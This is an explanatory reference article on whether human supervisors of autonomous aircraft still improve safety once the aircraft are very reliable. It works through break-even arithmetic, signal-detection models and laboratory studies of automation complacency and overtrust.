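# Whether human intervention still adds safety once autonomous aircraft are more reliable than people

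## What supervisors of autonomous aircraft do, and why their value is disputed

Onboard software, with some help from computers on the ground, keeps an autonomous aircraft stable, steers it along its route and lands it. Most operators still assign a person to supervise the flight. This supervisor, usually on the ground, monitors one or more aircraft and may intervene. An intervention is any action that changes what the aircraft would otherwise have done.

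Supervisors already do this work for delivery drones. Wing, a sister company of Google, has made over 800,000 commercial deliveries. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), presented at a regional aviation meeting, gives the company's own figures for how many aircraft one pilot may oversee: 32 under one set of US rules, 100 under another and 50 in Australia. Other companies plan to supervise passenger aircraft in the same way.

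A human supervisor can make an autonomous aircraft safer by catching its failures. As the aircraft fails less often, the supervisor has fewer failures to catch, but each mistaken intervention can still cause an accident. Past some level of reliability, the supervisor could therefore make flying more dangerous. The dispute is over whether that level exists in practice and where it lies.

### One supervised flight

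Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023) describes a supervised flight from booking to landing, as planned for 2028 to 2032. The aircraft is an electric air taxi for four to six passengers, developed with Boeing's subsidiary Wisk, and a typical trip covers 30 to 60 nautical miles. In May 2026, Wisk (2026) announced the first flight of its second test aircraft, which took off vertically, hovered and manoeuvred to measure its performance.

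Before departure, a fleet manager, who does the job of an airline dispatcher, prepares a file with the route, timing, expected battery use and alternative landing sites. The supervisor reviews the file and either rejects it or accepts it and becomes legally responsible for the flight. After accepting the file, the supervisor uploads it to the aircraft, obtains clearance from air traffic control and sends a signal authorising takeoff. The aircraft then takes off by itself at some point within its time slot.

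The software does nearly everything in flight. It holds the aircraft steady and keeps it on a published route. It also continuously checks whether the battery will last to the planned landing site, and diverts to another if it won't. If a collision threatens, the aircraft takes evasive action immediately, without anyone's approval. The supervisor may look after up to three aircraft, using a workstation that displays each one's position, energy reserve and technical health, along with weather and traffic. The supervisor also talks to air traffic control by voice.

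The supervisor can switch the aircraft to another route from a stored database, or order a new heading or altitude when an air traffic controller asks for one. If the software has begun an emergency procedure, the supervisor can override it. If the landing site refuses the aircraft, the supervisor decides whether it should hold, arrive later or go elsewhere. Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* also lists a command for an immediate precautionary landing. The workstation it describes has no stick or pedals, so the supervisor cannot fly the aircraft from the ground, and the aircraft carries out every command itself.

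If the radio link fails, the supervisor loses all of this authority. The aircraft continues along the route that controllers last cleared and tries to restore the link. If it cannot, it transmits code 7400 to alert controllers to the lost link. The supervisor contacts air traffic control by some other means and otherwise waits. If a motor or battery also fails, the onboard software handles it alone. Boeing assumes that the aircraft can complete its flight safely in this condition, so engineers must build it to cope without a supervisor even if it will have one.

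Drone operations are simpler. Wing's pilots have no joystick or camera feed. They watch the flights, the weather and other air traffic, and respond to alerts, according to Blanks in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. A Wing drone that cannot finish its delivery returns to base or makes a slow landing. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* says that a drone landing this way aims for trees or fields, where people are less likely to be.

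Pilots at UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, can send a drone only four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency land. *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), a permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the company's plan for pilots to use these commands from a control room in Kentucky, at first with one pilot for each drone. A ground radar detects other aircraft, and the drone's icon on the pilot's screen changes colour as one approaches. When the icon turns yellow and an audible "caution" sounds, the pilot may manoeuvre. When it turns red, the other aircraft is on course to pass within 250 feet vertically and 2,000 feet horizontally, and the pilot must manoeuvre. If the link drops because the system's main flight computer has failed, the drone waits a set time, then flies to the nearest safety zone and lands. A parachute opens automatically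 if the drone leaves its safe flight limits.

### Remote control, approval and override

The phrase "a human in the loop" can refer to several arrangements. In remote control, a person steers the aircraft continuously over the radio link, which none of the three operations above allows. Where a person approves decisions, the software proposes an action and waits for the person to agree. Where a person monitors with power to override, the software acts by itself unless the person stops it. If the person is inattentive, the flight is delayed when approval is required but proceeds when the person is only monitoring.

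A Boeing supervisor's type of authority would change within half an hour. The supervisor would approve the flight plan and takeoff, then monitor the aircraft during cruise and be able to override it. The supervisor would have no authority over the aircraft's stability, or over anything once the link is lost.

The red alert on the UPS screen does not fit this scheme well. There the pilot takes the action that avoids a collision, and without the pilot the drone would keep flying towards the other aircraft. An argument for removing supervisors can only apply to tasks that the aircraft already performs by itself.

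The kind of authority a supervisor has also limits the damage a mistake can do. A needless diversion is less dangerous than a wrong stick movement, which can put an aircraft into the ground within seconds. The diversion still carries some risk. Boeing's planners note that electric aircraft of this type have little capacity to hover or re-route, so a detour uses up margin the aircraft may need later.

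### Two meanings of "more reliable than people"

Calling an autonomous aircraft more reliable than people can mean that it has fewer accidents on average than aircraft with human pilots, or that it makes better decisions at the particular moments when a person would step in. An aircraft can have fewer accidents on average without making better decisions at those moments.

Suppose, with invented figures, that piloted aircraft have one accident in 100,000 flights and autonomous aircraft have one in a million. The autonomous aircraft are ten times safer on average. If a supervisor oversaw a million autonomous flights, these rates would not be enough to determine whether the supervisor would notice and save the one flight that was going to crash, how many of the other 999,999 they would interrupt, or what would result from those interruptions.

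If the doomed flight was heading for a landing pad where ground staff saw a parked vehicle that the sensors missed, one call to the supervisor might have saved it. A supervisor who can prevent such accidents would be worth having even for a very reliable aircraft. If supervisors mostly intervene when the aircraft does something that is correct but looks odd, however, they could do harm even with a mediocre aircraft. The break-even failure rate is the rate at which supervisors prevent as many accidents as they cause.

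Manufacturers tend to use the first meaning. Wisk holds that only autonomy can bring the increased safety that air taxis need. Boeing requires that supervising several aircraft at once prove at least as safe as existing piloted flight. An operation could easily meet that requirement and still be less safe than the same aircraft with nobody watching. The dispute over supervisors concerns the second meaning, because a supervisor affects safety only when intervening.

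### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for doubting the supervisor's value comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short review of other people's research by a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. Its argument is persuasive because of how the steps connect.

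She begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, especially in timing and force. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. When they take control, the process may start to swing back and forth around its target, and they then struggle to tell whether the equipment is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. Operators also need more skill than usual at these moments, because something has already gone wrong.

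Taking over also requires knowledge. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Somebody who must take over suddenly has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

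Bainbridge drew on studies of attention to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs alarms, but somebody must still notice when the alarms fail, and an operator will not do this well if the system has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

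Finally, she argued that the operator who monitors the computer has "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check the computer's decisions. The operator cannot follow those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree. She recommended better alarms, displays and practice rather than removing the operator. She also observed that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

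Only some steps of this argument apply to autonomous aircraft. The decay of manual skill matters little for a supervisor who has no manual controls. The points about knowledge and attention apply more strongly, if anything, because Wisk wants to open the job to people who have never been pilots and would have no earlier skills to draw on. Boeing's planners partly agree with the argument. They write that people are poor at simple monitoring, and they have software detect deviations from the flight plan and alert the supervisor.

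Two of the mechanisms in her argument are now called complacency and skill decay. Complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has worked well, which delays or prevents the detection of its failures. Skill decay is loss of the ability to perform a task correctly through lack of practice. A complacent supervisor fails to act, so the flight ends as it would have without a supervisor. This does harm only where the designers relied on the supervisor to act, as with the red alert. A supervisor whose skill has decayed may also fail to act, but may instead act wrongly, which can destroy a flight that was safe.

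Much of Bainbridge's argument concerns operators failing to rescue a system that has gone wrong, which can show at most that a supervisor adds little or no safety. Showing that a supervisor makes flying less safe also requires evidence of wrong actions on flights that were going well. She writes less about such actions, although she mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

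### The two positions

Some people expect a rarely needed supervisor to do more harm than good, because almost every flight the supervisor might interrupt is safe. As the aircraft improve, there are fewer failures to catch but no fewer chances for a false alarm, so when supervisor and software disagree, the supervisor is increasingly likely to be the one in error. The software may have more information and may be following a sound plan that looks alarming on a screen. The supervisor is legally responsible for the flight, which is a reason to intervene, but has little recent practice in doing so. Watching more closely may not help, because the supervisor will also see more to worry about. Training is limited too because, as Bainbridge pointed out, instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

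The opposing position starts from the same unknown fault. Designers cannot foresee everything, and Bainbridge listed their errors as a major source of operating problems. An aircraft's safety record covers only the conditions it has met so far. A software oversight is present in every aircraft of the fleet and may stay hidden until a new combination of weather, traffic and damage exposes it. Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. Written procedures have the same gaps as the software because the same kind of people wrote both. A person can improvise and can use information that the aircraft's sensors do not pick up, such as a controller's tone of voice or a passenger's call for help. On this view, a long period without rescues does not show that the supervisor is unnecessary.

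Some drone operators have argued for this second view to the US government, which has proposed a rule for drones flown beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the proposal was still under review in December 2026. Under the rule, staff would give high-level commands instead of controlling the drones directly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarised the objection that this removes "the safety backstop of human intervention". The objectors had a commercial interest, because the change would ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots.

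Both sides can cite Bainbridge, who thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure but are less effective when time is short. A supervisor's value may therefore depend largely on how long the emergency lasts. A supervisor who has to choose another landing site for an air taxi with a healthy battery probably has some minutes to think and somebody to ask, while a drone pilot whose icon has just turned red has neither.

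## Calculating when a supervisor stops adding safety

Both positions make claims about how many accidents supervisors prevent and how many they cause. Settling the question requires measurements, but arithmetic can show which ones matter and how much each would have to change to alter the answer.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, asked whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method is to calculate each candidate's expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and to choose the candidate with the higher total. This requires knowing how likely each candidate is to miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures occur, and the value of right and wrong decisions.

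Whether a person or a machine is the better choice can depend on how often failures occur, even if their error rates stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. A machine misses 20% of failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of normal cases, and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one case in 100 is a failure, misses account for most of the expected harm, and the person is the better choice, with about half the expected harm of the machine. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, the machine is the better choice, because the person's false alarms raise the expected harm to nearly four times that of the machine.

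This comparison assigns the job to either the software or the person. In a supervised aircraft, the software flies and the person can override it, so the calculation has to measure how much safety the person adds beyond what the software provides alone.

### The break-even failure rate

The following derivation is this reference's own. It applies the same expected-value reasoning to a supervised flight and counts only accidents.

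Let p be the unsupervised failure rate, the probability per flight that the aircraft would have an accident if left alone. The supervisor saves a share r of those flights, the rescue rate. On a flight that would have ended safely, the supervisor intervenes with probability f, the mistaken intervention rate. Each mistaken intervention causes an accident with probability c. The probability of an accident on a supervised flight is then

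p(1 − r) + (1 − p)fc

The first term covers failures that the supervisor does not save, and the second covers safe flights that the supervisor turns into accidents. Without a supervisor the probability would be p. The supervisor's net benefit is the difference:

pr − (1 − p)fc

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

p* = fc / (r + fc)

Above p*, the supervisor prevents more accidents than they cause. Below it, they cause more than they prevent.

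Suppose a supervisor saves half of the flights that would have crashed (r = 0.5), intervenes by mistake on one safe flight in 10,000, and causes an accident in one of 100 mistaken interventions. The break-even failure rate is then about two in a million. The table applies these invented figures to ten million flights at three levels of reliability.

| Unsupervised failure rate | Accidents with nobody watching | Prevented by supervisors | Caused by supervisors | Accidents with supervisors |
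|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 in a million | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

Supervisors cut accidents by 40% when the aircraft fails once in 100,000 flights, but if they behave the same way when it fails once in 10 million, they make accidents about ten times as frequent. Their mistakes alone cause about ten accidents in ten million flights, so the supervised fleet's accident rate can't fall below that, however reliable the aircraft becomes, unless f or c falls.

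The formula also shows how often a supervisor can be wrong and still improve safety. If one mistaken intervention in 100 causes an accident, each rescue offsets 100 mistakes. Supervisors in the top row of the table make 1,000 mistaken interventions and 50 rescues, or 20 mistakes per rescue, so they improve safety. Those in the bottom row make 2,000 mistakes per rescue, so they reduce it. A supervisor may therefore improve safety despite being wrong in nearly every disagreement with the software, which weakens the argument that supervisors do harm simply because they are usually wrong.

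The calculation treats all accidents as equally bad and assumes that p describes an aircraft that can complete the flight by itself. If designers have left a task to the supervisor, as UPS Flight Forward did with its red collision alert, removing the supervisor without replacing that task would raise p.

### Why outflying a human pilot is a different threshold

The formula does not include a human pilot's accident rate. Suppose again that piloted aircraft have 10 accidents per million flights, and that an autonomous aircraft has 5. The supervisor from the example would lower the autonomous aircraft's rate to 3.5. Any autonomous aircraft that would have between 2 and 10 accidents per million flights on its own is safer than a piloted one and would still benefit from this supervisor.

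A supervisor can also reduce safety even when replacing the software with a human pilot would improve it. If a nervous supervisor interrupts one safe flight in 100, the break-even rate rises to about two in 10,000. An aircraft that fails once in 10,000 flights is ten times worse than the human pilot, yet this supervisor would raise its accident rate by half.

### What happens if the supervisor changes too

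The table holds the supervisor's behaviour constant while the aircraft improves. This is unrealistic if Bainbridge is right that people who rarely have to act lose knowledge and attention. If the rescue rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the break-even rate rises tenfold, to about two in 100,000. The supervisor would then do more harm than good on an aircraft that they had made considerably safer before their rescue rate fell.

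But complacency should reduce both kinds of intervention. A supervisor who barely looks at the screen misses real failures, but also the odd but harmless manoeuvres that might have alarmed them. If complacency also cuts the mistaken intervention rate tenfold, to one in 100,000 flights, the break-even rate returns to about two in a million. The supervisor then does less good and less harm. At one failure in 100,000 flights, they prevent about 4% of accidents instead of 40%. At one in 10 million, they roughly double the accident rate instead of multiplying it by ten.

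Complacency therefore lowers r, but the case for harm also requires f to stay high, and complacency alone doesn't show that it does. Skill decay could raise f if supervisors forget what normal operation looks like, and could raise c if they forget how to divert safely.

The mistaken intervention rate might also fall because more reliable software may behave more predictably and alarm the supervisor less often. If p and f fall in the same proportion and r and c stay constant, the supervisor continues to prevent the same share of accidents and never reaches break-even. Better aircraft therefore eventually make supervisors harmful only if mistaken interventions fall more slowly than failures, after allowing for any change in r and c.

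### How much evidence should a supervisor require?

So far r and f have been separate numbers, but both depend on how readily the supervisor intervenes. Someone who intervenes at the slightest sign of trouble will save more flights but also interrupt more safe ones. Signal-detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on ambiguous evidence, describes this trade-off.

A supervisor can be modelled as reducing everything on the screen to one number, the apparent danger of the flight. The numbers for safe flights form a bell curve, and those for doomed flights form another of the same width, centred higher up. The curves overlap, so some safe flights look more dangerous than some doomed ones. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, or d′. A supervisor with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of flight apart, and a higher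 d′ means telling them apart more reliably.

The supervisor intervenes when the number exceeds some threshold. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, which also reports two laboratory experiments, give the rule for setting it. They express the threshold as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence must be on a doomed flight than on a safe one. When correct decisions cost nothing, their formula reduces to

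β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false intervention / cost of a miss]

The first bracket is the odds against failure before the supervisor has seen anything. The supervisor therefore needs stronger evidence to justify intervening when failures are rarer, though weaker evidence is enough when missing a failure would do more harm.

Suppose a supervisor has a d′ of 3 and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false intervention. If the aircraft fails once in 1,000 flights, the odds against failure almost exactly cancel that ratio, so β is about 1 and the ideal threshold is halfway between the peaks of the two curves. At that threshold, the supervisor catches about 93% of failures and interrupts about 7% of safe flights. If the aircraft fails once in a million flights, β rises to about 1,000 and the ideal threshold moves well into the upper tail of the safe curve. With d′ unchanged, the supervisor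 should now catch only 21% of failures and interrupt about one safe flight in 14,000.

Studies that find people catching fewer failures as a system improves are therefore hard to interpret. The drop may come from complacency, but an attentive and perfectly rational observer would also catch fewer, because most apparent signs of failure in a very reliable aircraft are false alarms.

### Why an ideal observer never does net harm

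The ideal supervisor in the last example makes about 340 mistaken interventions for every failure they catch. If a mistaken intervention causes an accident one time in 1,000, and catching a failure always saves the flight, the supervisor still reduces accidents by about 14%. As the aircraft improves further, the reduction shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative.

An ideal observer cannot reduce expected safety, because doing nothing is always an option. The observer intervenes only when the evidence gives intervention a positive expected benefit, and otherwise leaves the flight as it would have been, so the total expected benefit is never negative. This is consistent with the break-even formula because the formula holds f constant as p falls, while an ideal observer reduces f as failures become rarer.

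For a supervisor to make flying less safe, then, something must go wrong with the decision, with the action or with the information.

The supervisor may set the threshold too low. Suppose they learned the job when the aircraft failed once in 1,000 flights, and they keep the same threshold after it improves to one failure in a million. They continue to interrupt 7% of safe flights, and the accident rate becomes 67 per million instead of one. Personal incentives can also lower the threshold. A supervisor who would lose their career over a crash on a flight they supervised, but would face no consequences for a needless diversion, has good reason to divert more often than safety requires.

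A supervisor with a sensible threshold may also carry out the intervention badly or underestimate its danger. If the true chance of an accident after a mistaken diversion is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the supervisor who was reducing accidents by 14% increases them by about 50%. The risk might be higher than assumed because, perhaps, the detour uses up battery margin.

Information can also mislead. A delayed position report or a faulty sensor can make a safe flight look doomed, and a supervisor who trusts the display will act on evidence that is much weaker than it seems.

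A supervisor who knew the relevant probabilities would avoid most of these conditions. But a supervisor who handles 10,000 flights a year would expect to see a one-in-a-million failure once in a century, too rarely to learn from experience what one looks like on a screen. Engineers would therefore have to calculate the ideal threshold and teach it to supervisors.

A d′ of 3 may also be optimistic. The flights that count towards p are those the software failed to save after using all the evidence it had. The supervisor needs to recognise danger on these flights, so their sensitivity depends on having information that the software lacked or used poorly. With a d′ of 1, an ideal observer of the one-in-a-million aircraft would practically never intervene, and would catch fewer than one failure in a billion.

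### What an alarm changes

An alarm changes the odds that something is wrong before the supervisor looks at anything else. Douer and Meyer explain that a person with a reliable alarm should use a lower threshold when it sounds and a higher one when it is silent.

Suppose the aircraft that fails on one flight in a million has an alarm that catches 90% of failures and sounds falsely on one safe flight in 10,000, and that the alarm's errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the flight is headed for failure is still under 1%, but that is about 9,000 times the usual chance. At those odds, an ideal supervisor would catch 99% of the failures that set off the alarm.

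The supervisor reduces accidents from 10 to about 8.6 in ten million flights without the alarm, and to about 1.3 with it. Engineers could instead let the alarm trigger a landing automatically, with no supervisor. If an automatic landing carries the same risk as a mistaken intervention and always saves a doomed flight, this would leave 2 accidents in ten million flights. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the alarm, while the supervisor filters out some of its false alerts and occasionally notices problems it missed. A fair test of supervision has to compare the supervisor with the best automatic use of the same alarm.

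The alarm also needs its own threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor that alerts a person, who then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alert. Designers usually set such an alarm to the best balance between misses and false alerts for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best combined performance of person and alarm, which depends heavily on how the person divides their attention. They concluded that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could improve performance a great deal. A supervisor with three air taxis has less time to examine an alert than a supervisor with one, so the right alarm setting may differ between them even if the aircraft are identical.

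### Redundancy calculations that leave out false interventions

A common argument for supervision treats the person as a backup. A hazard gets past two safeguards only when both miss it, so if they are independent, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. Radpour (2026) uses this calculation in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* to defend imperfect AI assistants in scientific laboratories. A researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an assistant that spots 70% together miss 6% (20% × 30%). If the researcher is tired and spots only half, the pair misses 15%.

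Applied to an aircraft, the same multiplication gives an accident rate of p(1 − r), which is the formula for a supervised flight without its second term. This rate is lower than p for any supervisor who ever saves a flight, so the calculation favours adding a person however reliable the aircraft is and however many safe flights that person interrupts. For the aircraft that fails once in 10 million flights, adding the supervisor from the first example halves the accident rate by this calculation, but multiplies it by ten when mistaken interventions are also counted.

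Radpour has a reason to leave out the second term. The paper treats a false warning in a laboratory as "operational friction", because the researcher pauses, looks around and continues working. This makes c close to zero in the break-even formula, so break-even is also close to zero and an extra observer nearly always helps. But if a pilot or supervisor diverts because of a false warning, the flight path changes and c is no longer negligible. The laboratory argument would apply better to a supervisor who could only ask the aircraft to recheck something.

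The possible gain from redundancy also depends on how often the first safeguard fails. In Radpour's figures, the assistant reduces the share of hazards missed by 14 percentage points for the alert researcher and 35 for the tired one. If an aircraft fails once in a million flights, even a perfect supervisor could prevent only one accident per million, so a very small amount of harm from the supervisor is enough to outweigh the benefit.

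### When person and software share an error

Multiplying miss rates also works only if the two safeguards fail independently. Radpour acknowledges this and calls correlated errors, such as a person uncritically accepting the AI's wrong answer, the most dangerous case.

A supervisor on the ground may make the same errors as the aircraft because both rely on the same data. Much of the information on Boeing's planned workstation, for example, has to come from the aircraft itself. If a faulty sensor shows a full battery, the software will continue the flight and the supervisor will see no reason to object.

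Suppose the supervisor saves half of the failures caused by faulty decisions but none of those caused by faulty data. If 90% of the remaining failures come from faulty data, the overall rescue rate is 0.05. The break-even rate rises from two in a million to two in 100,000, as it did for the supervisor whose attention had lapsed. Complacency might have compensated by reducing mistaken interventions, but shared sensors don't reduce them and may even add to them, since a false reading of a nearly empty battery could prompt a diversion.

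Signal-detection theory gives a similar result for two observers who pool their evidence. If each has a d′ of 3 and their errors are independent, the pair has a d′ of about 4.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair's d′ is about 3.5. If they make exactly the same errors, it stays at 3, so the second observer adds nothing.

Dependence may or may not get worse as aircraft improve. Engineers may remove the errors that cross-checking can reveal and leave mostly those in which every instrument gives the same false reading. But some of the remaining failures may be obvious to a person with a separate source of information. A call from ground staff helps the supervisor more than another display of the aircraft's own data.

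### Time pressure and the rejected takeoff

The values of r and c can also change within seconds. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed this for an airliner whose engine fails during its takeoff run. Pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. According to *Adaptive Automation* (2003), his handbook chapter summarising the work, pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop.

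The model calculates the expected loss from each choice once an engine-failure alert has appeared. It assumes that the sensor may give a false alert and that the pilot may misread the situation or be unable to tell whether the alert is genuine. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki proved that the best arrangement changes during the takeoff run. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

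A one-second hesitation does little harm at low speed, but near V1 it may lead the pilot to start braking when too little runway remains. The pilot's authority thus goes from useful to dangerous within a few seconds, even though neither the pilot nor the computer has become more reliable. In the original paper, Inagaki concluded that the decision should be "neither fully automated" nor always left to the pilot.

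Better displays can help the pilot, but may not help enough. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so the pilot must interpret the message under pressure. According to the model, a pilot who kept authority throughout would need a display that read "Go" or "Abort". When Inagaki and two colleagues tested such improvements, decisions were still less accurate than when authority could pass between person and computer.

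Data from real takeoffs support the concern about human judgement but also show a limit of the model. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2010) judged that pilots should have continued the takeoff in 44% of the high-speed rejections it studied, down from 51% before a training aid was introduced. But 82% of the rejections had nothing to do with the engines, so a computer that responded correctly to every engine alert would not have dealt with them. The 44% error rate also does not prove that pilots should lose the authority to reject a takeoff. That depends on how many accidents the right and wrong rejections prevented or caused, and some of the right ones may have been very valuable.

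For a supervised aircraft, this means calculating a separate break-even rate for each kind of intervention. A supervisor might improve safety when choosing an alternative landing site several minutes ahead, but reduce it when intervening in the last seconds before touchdown. A single rate for the whole flight would hide this difference, whereas separate rates would let designers remove only the harmful kinds of authority.

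### Formulas that measure something else

Some published formulas look like answers to the same question but concern other quantities. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) sets the threshold for human override at h/(h + a), which has almost the same form as p*. The term h is the penalty for a human takeover, such as the mental effort of switching attention, and a is the penalty to the autonomous system for switching. The threshold applies to q, the probability that the human will successfully override when the system hasn't asked for help.

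To be worthwhile, an override must be better than leaving the software in control, which requires q times the advantage of human control to exceed h. It must also be better than an agreed handover, which is certain to succeed but reduces the benefit by an extra a. Both conditions can hold only when q is at least h/(h + a). Below this threshold, leaving the software in control or arranging a handover is always at least as good as a unilateral override. The threshold does not include accident rates, so operators cannot use it to determine how reliable an aircraft must be before supervision stops helping.

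The theorem assumes that the vehicle's motion follows linear equations, that costs grow with the square of the deviation from the target, and that the probability of override is known. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone that moved only up and down, with a simulated human. Its total cost, which combined control errors and switching, was 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant automation. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35% and 47%. Their comparison with a simple rule, which called in the human whenever the drone strayed too far from its target, is more relevant to supervision. That rule's cost was 55.3, worse than either controller alone. A poor switching rule can thus cancel the advantage of having two controllers, at least in a simulation that counted tracking costs rather than crashes.

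Another measure concerns how much a person influences the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. For a system with one automated decision Y and one final action Z, the human's share is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The human's share is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automated decision is known, divided by the total uncertainty about that action. The share is zero if the software's decision always determines the action, and one if the action is independent of that decision.

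Douer and Meyer applied this to a simplified autonomous weapon whose operator had the final word on every target. They found that the operator's share was still often low, because a rational operator with a much more capable machine would usually follow it. The calculation assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is, values outcomes the same way as its designers, and observes evidence unrelated to the machine's. It also assumes that the system's statistical behaviour does not change over time, and it ignores how long decisions take. An aircraft that improves with each software update, watched by a person who sees the aircraft's own sensor data, would break several of these assumptions.

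A low share suggests that a supervisor has little effect, but a high share does not mean that the effect is good. Suppose the software decides to land early on 1% of flights and the supervisor reverses one decision in 1,000, regardless of what the decision was. The supervisor's share is then about 13%, whether every reversal saves a flight or every reversal causes a crash.

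## Laboratory experiments on when people override automation

When a supervisor intervenes on a real flight, it is usually impossible to tell what would have happened otherwise, so the supervisor's rescues and mistakes are hard to count. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the machine is wrong, and can count both the failures people miss and the correct decisions they overrule. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades with simulated cockpits, control rooms and simple sorting tasks.

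### How often people notice a failure

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while the engines also needed watching. People who checked the engines themselves noticed 70% of the malfunctions, according to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of experiments on detecting failures. When an automatic system checked the engines and people only monitored it, they noticed less than 40%. Pilots did better, but still noticed less than 60%.

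In another experiment, the same researchers found that people caught fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable. People may have been complacent, or they may have been responding sensibly to rarer failures, as an ideal observer would. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter also has to count how often people report a failure that isn't there.

Studies disagree on whether people notice failures better when they control a system or when they monitor it. Kessel and Wickens had people press a trigger when the behaviour of a tracking task suddenly changed, and found that they were faster and more accurate when steering than when watching an automatic system steer. Ephrath and Curry found the reverse with 15 professional pilots, who landed a simulator in zero visibility with one or both of two control axes automated. The pilots missed failures only on an axis they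 were flying by hand. Gawron favours Rouse's suggestion that controlling a system helps people notice failures if it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them. A simple tracking task may do both, whereas landing an airliner in zero visibility takes up most of a pilot's attention.

A supervisor on the ground gets no cues from the controls, but also doesn't have to steer. How often they rescue the aircraft may depend more on how noticeable the failure is. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. They missed fewer when they had a warning light. The 24 pilots tested by Beringer and Harris responded to a fast uncommanded roll within five seconds. When an attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level,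 drifted slowly, they took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes.

These differences matter because software can also detect conspicuous failures, so a supervisor may be left mostly with the subtle ones, which people are slow to notice.

Pilots can also notice a failure but respond to it incorrectly. Some of the pilots in the 1968 study noticed the failure but blamed the wrong axis, disconnected the wrong axis, or switched off the whole autopilot when only part of it had failed. Researchers who counted only detections would score all of these responses as successes.

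### Following a wrong diagnosis

People can also act wrongly because they trust a machine too much. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Software keeps the oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When a component breaks, an alarm comes on and a computer aid suggests a diagnosis. The operator can check it on other displays, and most diagnoses take only two to four readings to verify.

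Bahner and colleagues ran two earlier experiments with this kind of simulation, in which the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. In one experiment 21% of participants followed it, and in the other 75% did. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the readings they needed. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to skip the checks, so it may help to let supervisors experience some false alerts before they start work.

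Manzey and colleagues found that some participants opened a display that contradicted the automated diagnosis and followed the diagnosis anyway. Some of them gave the contradictory reading too little weight, while others seemed to look at it without taking it in. A log of which screens a supervisor opened would therefore not prove that the supervisor understood them.

A supervisor who trusts the flight software too much intervenes less, both when intervention is needed and when it is not. But trusting alarms too much can lead to more mistaken interventions. For example, if an alarm wrongly reports a failing battery, the supervisor may divert an aircraft that was in no danger.

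Sarter and Schroeder found a similar problem with pilots who used an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. When the aid's advice was correct, the pilots made more correct decisions than with no aid, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only showed where the ice was.

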